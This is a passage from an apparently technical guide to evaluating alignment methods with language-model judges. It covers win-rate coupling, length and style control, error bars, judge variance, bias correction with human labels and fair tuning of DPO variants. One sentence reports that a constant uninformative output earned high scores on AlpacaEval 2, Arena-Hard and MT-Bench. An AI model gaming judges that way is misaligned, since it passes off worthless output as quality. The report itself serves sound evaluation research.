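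| Rule for ties | A's win rate, separate random numbers | A's win rate, shared random numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Only wins count | 30% | 10% |
| Ties count half | 55% | 55% |
| Ties dropped | 60% | 100% |
| Ties count as successes | 80% | 100% |

Corvelo Benz and colleagues show that coupling can also change the ranking of three or more models. In their example, three models answer two prompts, each with one good and one bad answer. The table gives each model's win rate, averaged over both prompts and both opponents. The last column uses a different rule for ties and is calculated from the same probabilities.

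| Model | Good answers, prompt 1 | Good answers, prompt 2 | Only wins count, separate | Only wins count, shared | Ties count half, separate or shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 100% | 15.45% | 5.25% | 50.38% |
| 2 | 48% | 90% | 15.68% | 2.25% | 49.63% |
| 3 | 50% | 89% | 16.23% | 3.00% | 50.00% |

When only wins count, model 3 comes first if the models use separate random numbers, but model 1 comes first if they share them. When ties count half, model 1 comes first in both cases. It also gives the most good answers, 70% against 69% and 69.5% for the other two. The reversal in this example depends on giving no credit for ties.

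Even when ties count as half a win, the win rate can favor a model that is no better on average. Suppose two models, A and B, each give answers worth 1, 2 or 3 points equally often. If they generate answers using separate random numbers, each has a 50% win rate. But if they share random numbers that pair A's 2 with B's 1, A's 3 with B's 2, and A's 1 with B's 3, A wins two-thirds of the comparisons, although both models still average 2 points.

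Corvelo Benz and colleagues tested coupling on 500 questions from Chatbot Arena users, with ten random seeds and GPT-4o as the judge. They compared three Llama models of different sizes and three compressed versions of the largest, which has 8 billion parameters. The results below are for the top two models and count only wins.

| Model | Average win rate, separate | Average win rate, shared |
|---|---|---|
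| Llama 8B | 38.6% | 36.7% |
| Llama 8B, compressed to 8 bits | 38.3% | 35.6% |

The uncompressed model and one other model were statistically indistinguishable and shared first place with separate random numbers, but the uncompressed model came first alone when the numbers were shared. Sharing them also generally lowered win rates, at least partly because there were more ties, including 24% more between these two models. The other four models kept their order, so the effect on the ranking was small.

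The two procedures estimate different quantities, so the right choice depends on the purpose. Someone choosing between two chatbots will receive separately generated answers, so separate random numbers are suited to estimating how often one chatbot's answer would be better than the other's. An engineer who wants to know what a small modification changed has more reason to use shared numbers, which remove many differences due to luck. Even then, the win rate depends partly on which answers the shared numbers happen to pair.

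Evaluators can also remove the randomness by generating answers at temperature zero, as Jindal and colleagues do. This makes the comparison easier to repeat, but the result may not hold for the answers users get from a product that samples at a higher temperature.

### Adjusting for length

Longer answers tend to win more often, and alignment training can make answers longer. A higher win rate may therefore reflect extra words more than better content. Dubois and colleagues' *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* estimates how often the judge would prefer a model's answers if they were as long as the baseline's.

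The evaluator starts with the judge's preference and the difference in length for each instruction, then fits a logistic regression that predicts the preference:

P(model preferred) = σ(θ + φ · tanh(Δ / s) + ψ · γ)

θ is the model's general advantage over the baseline. Δ is the length of the model's answer minus the length of the baseline's, and s is the standard deviation of these differences. The function tanh limits the effect of extreme differences, because its value always stays between −1 and 1. φ measures how strongly length is associated with winning for this model. γ represents the difficulty of the instruction, and ψ allows the model's advantage to change with difficulty.

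The evaluator then sets the length term to zero, keeps the other terms, and averages the predictions over all 805 instructions:

length-controlled win rate = average of σ(θ + ψ · γ)

For example, suppose θ = 0.2, φ = 1 and ψ = 0. When the model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, its predicted chance of winning is σ(0.2 + 0.76), or about 72%. At equal length, it is σ(0.2), or about 55%, so most of the apparent lead is associated with length.

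Dubois and colleagues tested the length adjustment by telling AlpacaEval's baseline model to write more or less than usual, then comparing the new answers with its normal ones. Asking for more detail raised its win rate from 50% to 64.3%, and asking for brevity lowered it to 22.9%. After the adjustment, the win rates were 51.6% and 41.9%. The adjustment also raised the Spearman correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking and Chatbot Arena's from 0.94 to 0.98, where 1 means identical order.

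The first result is better evidence that length control reduces the reward for wordiness. Agreement with Chatbot Arena is also useful evidence, but Arena's voters may favour longer answers too, so a benchmark could match their ranking while sharing some of their bias.

Papers calculate the length-controlled win rate in different ways. Krishnan and colleagues use a regression whose only predictor is the difference in character count between the two answers. Their length-controlled win rate is the predicted chance of winning when the answers are equally long. On two of their seven datasets, this adjustment changed which method had the higher win rate against the starting model.

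| Dataset | Written instructions, raw | Written instructions, length-controlled | DPO, raw | DPO, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code-Pref | 71% | 65% | 67% | 73% |
| Truthy-DPO | 64% | 63% | 61% | 70% |

These results come from only 100 prompts on one dataset and 44 on the other, so neither ranking is reliable. When the judge compared the methods directly, the written instructions beat DPO by a wide margin on both datasets, before and after adjusting for length. The paper states that length control changes no result by more than 6 points, but DPO's result on Truthy-DPO changed by 9.

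Length control doesn't always favour the model with shorter answers. On HH-Helpful, a dataset of general requests, the written instructions made answers 466 characters shorter on average than the starting model's, yet length control lowered the win rate of those shorter answers from 55% to 51%. In the fitted regression, shorter answers must therefore have been more likely to win.

Readers can see these effects because Krishnan and colleagues publish both versions of each win rate. *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which compares ways of choosing preference data for DPO training, instead reports a length-controlled win rate against the SFT model and an average score for single answers. For Qwen3-8B-Base on Vicuna-Bench, a set of 80 questions, training only on the data selected by GPT-4 scores was better than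 training on all of it on one measure but not the other.

| Training data | Average single-answer score | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 8.21 | 62.1% |
| Pairs selected by GPT-4 scores | 8.28 | 52.2% |

The difference could come from the length adjustment, from comparing answers instead of scoring them, or from chance, since 80 questions are too few to reliably distinguish 52% from 62%. An unadjusted win rate would help show how much the length adjustment contributed.

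### When length is part of quality

Extra words can also make an answer better. If a user asks for the causes of a war, an answer that covers five of them will usually be longer than one that covers two. Correcting for length may then remove a real improvement.

The regression doesn't separate useful detail from padding, because it uses only verdicts, lengths and instructions. Suppose one alignment method trains a model to include steps its answers used to omit, and another trains it to repeat itself. If both produce answers of the same lengths and receive the same verdicts on the same instructions, they get the same length-controlled win rate. The adjustment corrects a bias in the second model's score, but it also hides a real improvement in the first model's answers.

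In Dubois and colleagues' test, brief answers still won only 41.9% of comparisons after length control, which leaves the same ambiguity. The judge may have kept some bias towards length, but the brief answers may also have left out things users would want.

The length-controlled win rate also depends on the fitted curve. If an alignment method makes almost every answer much longer than the baseline's, the data contain few pairs of equal length, so the win rate at equal length is an extrapolation. An evaluator could check it by asking both models for answers of about 200 words, but this would test how well they write to a limit instead of how they normally respond.

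Length is still worth adjusting for when comparing alignment methods, because a short instruction can make answers longer without any new training method. If a method's advantage disappears at equal length, its developers need other evidence that the extra text is useful, such as a count of required facts or a human assessment of completeness. The raw win rate describes how the judge responds to the answers as written, so readers may reasonably want both figures.

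### Controlling for style

Length is only one feature that can affect a vote. In 2024, Chatbot Arena's operators introduced style control, which extends the adjustment to formatting. They added style differences to the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A beats B) = σ(r_A − r_B + β · z)

Here z contains the differences between the two answers in length and in the numbers of headings, lists and pieces of bold text, and β contains a weight for each feature. The fit estimates β and the models' scores r together, but only r determines the ranking. AlpacaEval estimates a separate length effect for each model, while Arena uses the same style weights for every model.

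The adjustment moved some models considerably. GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose. This suggests that presentation contributed to the original ranking. It doesn't prove that the new ranking reflects true quality, because a numbered list can make instructions easier to follow and a longer answer can be more complete.

Style control can adjust only for features that someone has chosen and measured, so it doesn't correct for tone.

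These adjustments also don't guarantee that a high-scoring answer contains anything useful. Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) reported in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* that giving the same uninformative output to every prompt earned high scores on AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench. MT-Bench scores each answer individually, so the weakness lay in the judges as well as in pairwise comparison.

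## How large a difference must be before it counts

Suppose a new method wins 53% of its comparisons with a baseline and an older method wins 50%. With a different set of prompts, the older method might have come out ahead.

On AlpacaEval's 805 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of ±3.5 points. The difference between two independent win rates has a standard error √2 times as large, so the rates must differ by about 4.9 points to be statistically significant at the usual 95% level.

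An evaluation would fail to detect a true difference of 4.9 points half the time, because chance lowers the observed gap as often as it raises it. The true difference has to be 2.80 standard errors, rather than 1.96, for an 80% chance of detecting it. The table gives the figures in percentage points, assuming true win rates near 50% and no ties.

| Prompts | 95% interval for one win rate | Observed gap needed between two | True gap detected 80% of the time |
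|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±9.8 | 13.9 | 19.8 |
| 500 | ±4.4 | 6.2 | 8.9 |
| 805 | ±3.5 | 4.9 | 7.0 |
| 2,000 | ±2.2 | 3.1 | 4.4 |

Halving the error takes four times as many prompts. Comparing the two methods directly needs fewer prompts because it produces a single win rate, which on 805 prompts has to be only 3.5 points away from 50% to count.

### Analysing the same prompts in pairs

The 4.9-point figure treats the two win rates as if they came from separate sets of prompts. Usually both methods answer the same ones. Where the baseline's answer is poor, both tend to win, and where it is excellent, both tend to lose. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends using this overlap by calculating the difference on each prompt first. The standard error of the average difference is then

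SE(A − B) = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 · r · SE_A · SE_B)

where r is the correlation between the two methods' results across prompts. Suppose methods A and B each face the same baseline on 800 prompts.

| | B wins | B loses |
|---|---|---|
| **A wins** | 324 | 116 |
| **A loses** | 84 | 276 |

Method A's win rate is 55% and method B's is 51%. If their results are treated as independent, the interval around the 4-point gap is ±4.9 points, so it includes zero. But the methods had the same result on 600 prompts, and the correlation between their results is about 0.5. A paired calculation on the same data accounts for this correlation and narrows the interval to ±3.5 points, which puts A's lead between 0.5 and 7.5 points.

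When the two standard errors are equal, a correlation of 0.5 halves the variance. Miller's worked example gives a reduction of a third, but this is a slip, since his formula reduces the variance from 1/6 to 1/12, not 1/9. Detecting a 3-point difference in his example should therefore take about 727 questions, not 969.

Pairing doesn't always narrow the interval. If one method improves coding and harms poetry while the other does the reverse, the correlation r between their scores can be negative. The paired interval is then wider than the unpaired one, but it is still the correct one to use.

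*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates the noise from the choice of prompts, which pairing can reduce, from the noise in the answers a model generates. Evaluators can reduce the noise in the answers by averaging the scores of several answers per prompt. In Miller's example of a 198-question test, the smallest detectable difference is about 13 points with one answer per question, and generating ten roughly halves it. He advises against lowering the temperature to reduce this noise, because that can turn variation between answers into variation between prompts, which more answers can't reduce.

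The standard error also needs adjusting when prompts are related. MT-Bench produces 160 replies, but they come from 80 conversations, and a model that misunderstands a question will often get the follow-up wrong too. Miller's formula for grouped prompts made the standard error about three times as large on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage.

### Why more prompts don't settle disagreements between judges

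These intervals cover the choice of prompts and the randomness of the answers, but not a judge that is consistently wrong. Li notes that the cautious bound on sample size has the same limitation. Atul Anand's *Ask Which, Not How Good* includes the judge in the calculation.

A judge that favors one system's style of answering biases the comparison, and testing on more prompts doesn't remove that bias. (A system here is a model with a particular prompt configuration.) A judge that is equally strict with both systems doesn't bias the comparison, because it lowers their scores by the same amount.

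Anand's formula for the error in a system's average score, relative to other systems, is

error variance = V_prompt / n + V_judge / k + V_both / (nk) + V_repeat / (nkm)

Here n is the number of prompts, k the number of judges, and m the number of times each judge repeats each verdict. V_prompt measures how much the systems' relative strengths vary between prompts. V_judge measures how much judges disagree about particular systems, and V_both covers disagreements specific to one system, prompt and judge. V_repeat is the noise that makes a judge flip its verdict when asked again. The minimum detectable difference is

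1.96 × √(2 × error variance)

with the 2 because both systems' scores contain the error. As n grows, every term shrinks towards zero except V_judge / k, and only more judges can reduce that one.

The judge term belongs in the calculation when a paper claims that its method is better, because that claim implies that other competent judges would agree, and the evaluation sampled only one judge. A paper that claims only that GPT-4 Turbo prefers its method can leave the term out, because the evaluation tested that judge directly.

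*CyclicJudge* (2026) also reports large variance between judges on MT-Bench. For five models with average scores between 7 and 9, this variance ranged from 0.34 to 0.95, while the variance between repeated generations of the answers ranged from 0 to 0.27. Part of the variance between judges reflects general strictness, which cancels out when models are compared, so these figures overstate the effect on a ranking.

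### How finely marks can separate systems

Anand estimated the terms from about 350,000 judgements. Nine judges each scored the answers of 42 systems (14 models with three prompt configurations each) three times, on a scale from 0 to 5. The prompts were samples from MT-Bench, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, plus a fourth set, which Anand had screened for prompts on which systems' scores differ and which covered a slightly different group of systems.

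The study summarises each design with a reliability score, V_system / (V_system + error variance), where V_system is the variance of the systems' true scores. A score of 1 means no error, and 0.8 is the conventional minimum. With one judge and unlimited prompts, reliability can't exceed

ceiling = V_system / (V_system + V_judge)

The table gives this ceiling and the number of judges it takes to reach 0.8 with 30 prompts and three repeats.

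| Prompts | Ceiling, nine judges | Ceiling, six current judges | Judges needed, from the nine | Judges needed, from the six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.600 | 0.798 | 25 | 5 |
| AlpacaEval | 0.706 | 0.829 | 7 | 3 |
| Screened set | 0.746 | 0.929 | 2 | 1 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.792 | 0.918 | 2 | 1 |

The nine judges include a deliberately weak one, an outdated one, and a second copy of a model already on the panel. Anand treats the results from the other six as the main result, since few evaluators would choose these three today. With the six, a single judge can reach 0.8 on three of the four sets if there are enough prompts. On MT-Bench, the fourth set, the estimate is 0.798 with an interval from 0.68 to 0.87, so it is uncertain whether a single judge can reach 0.8 there.

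The marking instructions mattered about as much as the judges. Anand repeated the MT-Bench test using the benchmark's instructions, 1–10 scale, and reference answers for mathematics, reasoning and coding. With the same 38 systems, 33 prompts and eight judges, the ceiling rose from 0.623 to 0.798, and the number of judges needed fell from 18 to 3. The minimum detectable difference fell only from 0.61 to 0.56 points on a common 0–5 scale. The better protocol mostly spread the systems' scores further apart and did little to reduce the error around them.

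With one judge and all 80 MT-Bench questions, the general rubric has a minimum detectable difference of 0.54 points on the 0–5 scale, or nearly a whole point on MT-Bench's own scale. Anand found 17 published improvements on MT-Bench, all below 0.54 points, with a median of 0.17. The 0.54 figure comes from the nine-judge panel and is probably too high for a careful evaluation today, but the median published gain is less than a third of it.

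Error bars can miss the problem because many evaluators calculate them by resampling only the prompts, which ignores variation from the judge. In Anand's data, this understated the minimum detectable difference by a factor of 1.3 to 2.8. Evaluators can also improve precision without collecting more judgements. With 360 judgements per system on MT-Bench, the most precise design used six judges on 60 prompts, with no repeats. Judges from different developers are preferable. Five open-weight judges disagreed about twice as much across model families as within them, so a panel from one family is less independent than its size suggests.

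A panel's reliability can rise faster than its agreement with people. On an older set of expert-rated summaries, going from 10 items and one judge to 50 items and nine judges raised reliability from 0.711 to 0.959, but raised the panel's Kendall correlation with the experts only from 0.596 to 0.710.

### The floor for win rates

Most comparisons of alignment methods use win rates, so Anand ran a smaller pairwise experiment. Four judges compared answers from 12 systems with GPT-4o-mini's on 24 prompts, twice in each answer order. Eleven systems and 19 prompts had complete results in both orders. The single-judge ceiling was 0.986 (interval 0.934 to 1.000), far above the ceilings for marks. Anand concludes that the low ceilings come from marking answers against a rubric rather than from language-model judges in general.

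In pairwise judging, a system's win rate was 8.6 points higher when its answer came first, and for one system the advantage was 25 points. Even when both orders were used equally often, the smallest difference detectable with one judge was 19.1 points with 30 prompts, 10.1 with Arena-Hard's 500, and 9.8 with AlpacaEval's 805. With two judges and 805 prompts, it was 7.1 points. Anand collected 53 published win-rate gains, with a median of 7.0 points. At the benchmarks' usual sizes, 37 of them (70%) were too small to detect with one judge, and 27 (51%) were too small even with two.

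The paper says that the ceiling isn't to blame, and that 7 points is simply a small effect to find in a few hundred wins and losses. Its own numbers contradict this. The estimate of V_judge is 0.00110, so with one judge and unlimited prompts the floor would be

1.96 × √(2 × 0.00110) = 0.092, or 9.2 points

Going from 805 prompts to infinitely many would lower the floor by only 0.6 points, from about 9.8 to 9.2. The remaining 9.2 points come from disagreement between judges. Independent errors combine as squares, and √(9.2² + 3.4²) is about 9.8, so all other sources of error contribute about 3.4 points, close to the ±3.5 points of the paired example above. Because disagreement between judges accounts for most of the floor, adding a second judge lowers it much more than adding prompts can.

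The ceiling is 0.986 despite a 9.2-point floor because the ceiling depends on how much the systems differ. The systems tested ranged from GPT-3.5 Turbo to models several years newer, with win rates from 10% to 87%. Their true win rates had a standard deviation of about 28 points, compared with 3.3 points of disagreement between judges. Alignment methods applied to the same starting model usually have much closer win rates. If their true win rates had a standard deviation of 5 points and the judges disagreed as much as before, the ceiling would be 0.69. Judges may disagree less about similar systems, but this experiment can't show whether they do.

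The estimate of V_judge is also uncertain. It was 0.00034 when the system's answer came first and 0.00075 when it came second. Averaging the two orders gives 0.00110, though the average shouldn't have a larger variance than both. This is more likely due to sampling error than to the slight differences between the sets of systems and prompts. Without the 2023 models, one of the orders gives 0.00207. Across these estimates, the floor with unlimited prompts ranges from 5.1 to 12.6 points. If it is 5.1, more than half of the 53 published gains would probably exceed it.

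The 70% figure is therefore a rough warning. It comes from a single-author preprint whose data are available only on request. The preprint applies a floor from one small experiment to papers with other baselines, judges and prompts, as Anand acknowledges. A gain below the floor may also be real but too small for that evaluation to confirm. The formula does not allow for missed effects, so a true difference equal to the floor would go undetected half the time. For an 80% chance of detection, the floor would have to rise from 9.8 points to 14.

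### What published papers disclose

Readers often can't calculate a floor for a paper because it omits the necessary details. Anand had a language model check 312 papers from 2024 to 2026 for what they disclose about their evaluations. Anand's text gives 227 as the number of papers that compared systems using a judge, but the caption of the results table gives 92. The correct number is 227, because 159 of 227 is the reported 70.0% and no whole number out of 92 rounds to that. The caption is probably left over from an earlier draft.

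| Disclosure | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Names the judge | 91.2% |
| States the number of prompts | 70.0% |
| Reports any uncertainty | 45.8% |
| Gives the judge's exact version | 38.8% |
| Says whether the evaluation was repeated | 19.8% |
| Controls the order of the answers | 15.9% |

A person checked 30 of the papers without seeing the model's answers. On repetition, the person and the model disagreed about only one paper, so that figure looks sound. For the judge's version, the person counted 73% of the 30 papers and the model counted 53%, so the 38.8% figure may be much too low.

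### Correcting a judge with human labels

Adding judges averages out the preferences on which they differ, but not those they all share, such as a preference for confident answers. Detecting a shared preference requires human labels on a sample of the same comparisons.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adapt a formula that epidemiologists published in 1978 for imperfect medical tests. Let q₁ be the chance that the judge picks the model's answer when people prefer it, and q₀ the chance that it picks the baseline's answer when people prefer that. Then

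corrected win rate = (observed win rate + q₀ − 1) / (q₁ + q₀ − 1)

Suppose the judge reports a 60% win rate and is right 80% of the time in each direction. The corrected win rate is (0.6 + 0.8 − 1) / (0.8 + 0.8 − 1) = 0.4 / 0.6, or 66.7%. If people prefer a model on two-thirds of prompts, it wins 0.667 × 0.8 = 53.3% of prompts through correct verdicts and 0.333 × 0.2 = 6.7% through mistakes, which add up to the reported 60%. When the judge errs equally often in both directions, its errors move the reported win rate closer to 50%.

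Now suppose the judge is right 90% of the time when the model's answer is better and 70% when the baseline's is, perhaps because the model writes more confidently. The judge's average accuracy is still 80%, but the same observed win rate of 60% corrects to (0.6 + 0.7 − 1) / 0.6, or 50%, so the model's entire lead came from the judge's bias.

The correction makes the estimate less precise, because dividing by 0.6 magnifies the sampling error. With 805 prompts and known error rates of 20%, the interval around 66.7% is ±5.6 points. If the error rates are estimated from 200 human-labelled comparisons, 100 in each direction, the interval grows to about ±11 points. Having people label 200 random comparisons and reporting that result directly would have given an interval of about ±6.5 points without a judge.

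Lee and colleagues calculate how accurate a judge must be before the corrected result can be more precise than the human labels alone, even with unlimited machine verdicts. A judge that is equally accurate in both directions must be right more than about 85% of the time. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena votes met the condition, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini did meet it on AlpacaEval.

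The correction worked well on Chatbot Arena. GPT-4.1-mini judged six older models' answers, and Lee and colleagues estimated its error rates from a random tenth of the human votes. Over 100 random splits, the correction reduced the bias for all six models. The 95% intervals contained the true win rate 95% to 99% of the time, but they were wide, at roughly ±9 to ±13 points. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses similar estimates of a judge's error rates in a significance test, so that judge errors don't push the false positive rate above the evaluator's chosen limit.

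### When the correction fails

The formula divides by q₁ + q₀ − 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses at random. If a judge is right 55% of the time in each direction, the divisor is 0.1, so a one-point error in the observed win rate becomes a ten-point error in the corrected one.

The correction also assumes that the judge's error rates on the labelled sample apply to the answers under test. Lee and colleagues show that it remains unbiased if the share of wins differs between the two sets, but not if the judge's behaviour does. Alignment methods can easily break this assumption, because they change the length and tone of answers, which judges respond to. Suppose people prefer methods A and B to the baseline 50% of the time each. For A, the judge is right 80% of the time, whichever answer people prefer. For B, it is right 90% of the time when people prefer B and 70%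 of the time when they prefer the baseline. The judge therefore reports win rates of 50% for A and 60% for B. Correcting both with A's error rates gives 50% and 66.7%, which widens B's false lead from 10 points to about 17.

In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) found this in real data. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered questions from MMLU-Pro, a test with an answer key, and Mistral Large judged whether each answer was correct. The table gives Gemma's estimated lead in accuracy, in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

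| Estimate | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True lead | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Uncorrected verdicts | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Corrected, same error rates for both models | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Corrected, separate error rates | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| PPI++, separate labels | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |

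In biology, the judge was close to guessing on Gemma's answers (q₁ + q₀ − 1 was 0.09) and better on Qwen's (0.38). Correcting with the same error rates for both models put Gemma 33 points behind when it was ahead, and the interval excluded the true difference by a wide margin. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false confidence, but the interval was too wide to be useful.

PPI++, a form of prediction-powered inference, starts from the average human label and uses the judge only to refine it:

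estimate = average human label + λ × (judge's average on all answers − judge's average on labelled answers)

PPI++ reduces the weight λ towards zero when the judge is poor, so a bad judge adds little noise. But the labelled answers must be a representative sample of the evaluated model's own answers, so each new model requires new labels. PPI++ did best overall in Fiedler's tests, though it still overstated Gemma's lead in biology.

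Fiedler recommends checking whether the judge's accuracy differs between the models before using the same error rates for them, but passing this check isn't enough. In mathematics, the interval for the difference in accuracy included zero, yet correcting with shared error rates still turned a near-tie into an apparently significant 9-point deficit.

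## What to report when comparing alignment methods

A win rate can be precise even when the comparison behind it is unfair. If a team spends a month tuning its own method and an afternoon tuning a rival's, adding prompts and using better judges will make the measurement more accurate but won't correct for the unequal tuning. Running a fair comparison and reporting it fairly are separate tasks. A team can run a careful experiment but publish too little for anyone to check it, or fully document an unfair one.

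A fair comparison gives each method the same starting model, preference data, tuning effort, compute and decoding settings (the rules for drawing an answer from a model's probabilities). Readers should be able to tell from the report whether these were the same and what each method made better or worse.

### Eight methods on the same footing

Most of DPO's many successors were introduced with results showing that they beat it. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, tested DPO and seven related methods under common conditions. Two of the seven, ORPO and ASFT, normally combine supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and preference training in one stage, and they lack β, the setting that controls how strongly the other methods apply the preferences. The researchers gave both a separate SFT stage and a β.

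Adding a separate SFT stage to ORPO was enough to close its gap with DPO in one comparison. On Llama 3.1 8B, ORPO in its original form had a length-controlled win rate of 14.8% on AlpacaEval, compared with 23.4% for DPO. With the separate SFT stage, ORPO reached 24.1%.

The researchers then trained every method with a range of learning rates and values of β. The table gives each method's best length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval for two Llama models, and the mean win rate of its three best settings on the larger one. It also gives each method's average accuracy on six mathematics tests with Qwen2.5-14B. The labels "pairwise" and "pointwise" refer to the training objective, not the judging. A pairwise objective depends only on the difference between the scores of the preferred and rejected answers, while a pointwise objective pushes each score up or down separately.

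| Method | Objective | Llama 3B, best | Llama 8B, best | Llama 8B, mean of best three | Mathematics, Qwen 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Pairwise | 11.4% | 26.8% | 26.2% | 32.8% |
| IPO | Pairwise | 11.2% | 28.2% | 27.1% | 32.3% |
| SimPO | Pairwise | 10.6% | 27.7% | 27.0% | 31.5% |
| ORPO | Pairwise | 10.7% | 28.3% | 25.7% | 32.8% |
| APO-Zero | Pointwise | 10.4% | 23.2% | 22.5% | 30.8% |
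| NCA | Pointwise | 10.3% | 23.2% | 22.5% | 30.8% |
| Cal-DPO | Pointwise | 10.6% | 23.2% | 22.8% | 31.0% |
| ASFT | Pointwise | 10.6% | 20.8% | 20.3% | 30.8% |

On the 3B model, the eight methods were within 1.1 points of each other, about what noise would produce. They were also close on an easier task, summarising Reddit posts, where seven beat the reference summaries 90% to 93% of the time and ASFT did so 87% of the time.

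On the 8B model, every pairwise method beat every pointwise one, by 5.1 points on average. None of the 70 ways to split the eight methods into two groups of four gives a larger gap, so p = 1/70, or 0.014, the lowest value this test can produce. The same split appeared on Arena-Hard, on MT-Bench and with a different 7B model. It also appeared in the mathematics results, which need no judge, although the gap there was only about 1.5 points. All eight methods improved mathematics accuracy by at least 6.8 points over SFT alone, so using preference training at all mattered much more there than which kind was used.

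Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest a reason for the remaining gap. Adding the same amount to both answers' scores changes a pointwise objective but not a pairwise one, where it cancels like the constant c(x) in the Bradley–Terry model. Training with a pointwise objective may therefore use some of the model's capacity to shift both scores together instead of learning to rank difficult pairs. In their experiments with tiny networks, the gap appeared at intermediate sizes and vanished in larger ones. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove that it holds for language models.

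*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026), a larger study, similarly reports that none of 20 DPO variants outperformed the original across 100 training runs, after correcting for the number of comparisons. With only about five runs per variant, small improvements could have gone undetected. The paper also reports that the ranking of training methods changed between models of 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, so a result at one size may not hold at another.

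### What equal tuning means

The best AlpacaEval scores in the table above come from choosing among many settings by AlpacaEval score, which can inflate them, just as private testing can inflate Chatbot Arena scores. With 24 equally good settings and independent errors of 0.8 points, the inflation would average about 1.6 points, though it is probably smaller because the settings share the same prompts. It still matters, because ORPO ranks first on the 8B model by its best setting but last of the four pairwise methods by the mean of its best three.

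The number of settings tried also differed between methods. On the 8B model, it was 7 for SimPO, 18 for DPO and 36 for NCA. The pointwise methods generally had more settings tried, so unequal tuning can't explain why they lost.

Choosing settings on prompts outside the test set avoids inflating the test results. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) chose DPO and PPO settings by win rate on held-out prompts and used AlpacaEval only for the final test.

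A comparison of alignment methods can't make every resource equal at once. *Is it RL or Data?* (2026) compares GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that learns from both correct and incorrect answers, with fine-tuning on correct answers only. In two of its comparisons, both methods used the same prompts and 19,200 generated answers. In the main comparison, the prompts were the same, but fine-tuning had only 14,016 answers. The number of training steps was never equal, because learning from failures is part of what distinguishes GRPO. The paper states each of these differences, so readers can decide which ones matter.

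Its tuning was also deliberately unequal. The researchers used 27 runs to tune the simpler method and none to tune GRPO, for which they mostly followed a published recipe. Poor tuning of the simpler method therefore couldn't explain a win for GRPO. A small team can do the same by using all its tuning runs on the baseline, but it risks underestimating its own method.

### Why one setting per method misleads

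Most alignment methods have a setting that controls how far the model moves from its starting point. Moving further usually raises the win rate at first, but it also makes the model more likely to lose abilities or develop odd patterns in its outputs. Researchers therefore often plot win rate against KL divergence from the starting model, with one point for each setting.

Best-of-n sampling shows how much a single method can vary. If the model generates n outputs and the starting model generates one more as the opponent, each of the n + 1 outputs is equally likely to be the best. The opponent wins only if its output is the best, so

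win rate = n / (n + 1)

KL = ln n − (n − 1) / n

These formulas assume that the same reward model selects the output and judges the comparison, and that there are no ties. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) also derives the highest win rate any method could reach at each KL, and the last column uses that formula.

| n | Win rate against the starting model | KL | Highest possible win rate at that KL |
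|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 66.7% | 0.19 | 67.6% |
| 4 | 80.0% | 0.64 | 80.4% |
| 8 | 88.9% | 1.20 | 89.0% |
| 16 | 94.1% | 1.84 | 94.1% |

A paper could report a win rate of 67% or 94% for best-of-n, depending on which n the researchers chose. Whether best-of-n beats a DPO model with an 85% win rate therefore also depends on n, unless the researchers compare the two at the same KL.

The effect can be just as large in trained models. On the Reddit summaries, Gorbatovski and colleagues' results imply that with β fixed at 1, ORPO won about 83% of comparisons and ASFT about 44%. Tuning β raised these figures to 90% and 87%, which narrowed the gap from 39 points to 3.

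Overoptimization can also make the curve fall after a peak, and a single point doesn't show which side of the peak it is on. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) plots DPO's curve from four values of β, so a useful curve doesn't have to take dozens of runs.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the KL formula above is only an upper bound on the true KL. It is accurate when every possible output is unlikely, as with long answers. But suppose a model has just two possible outputs, one good and one bad, each with a probability of 50%. For best-of-10, the formula gives 1.40, while the true KL is 0.69.

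A low KL also doesn't guarantee that the answers look similar. Gui and colleagues trained a small model with DPO, with IPO and with their own method, which imitates best-of-n. Some DPO and IPO settings matched their method's win rate but nearly doubled the average answer length, and the measured KL didn't reflect this change. When a user asked for a list of dirty words, the model trained with their method declined in one short sentence, while the IPO model, with a similar win rate of about 85%, wrote a rambling paragraph. Papers that report a KL curve should therefore report answer lengths with it.

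Decoding settings can also change which method has the best curve. *InfAlign* (2024) compares ways of transforming the reward before training. The one with the highest win rate when the model writes a single answer is no longer the best when a product generates two or four answers and keeps the best.

### Losses that a win rate hides

A method can win most comparisons while making a model worse at something the prompts rarely test. Gorbatovski and colleagues' mathematics results for Qwen2.5-7B include an example. GSM8K contains school-level problems, and AIME is a competition for strong secondary-school students.

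| Model | GSM8K accuracy | AIME 2024 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 22.3% | 2.9% |
| After SFT | 66.8% | 0.8% |
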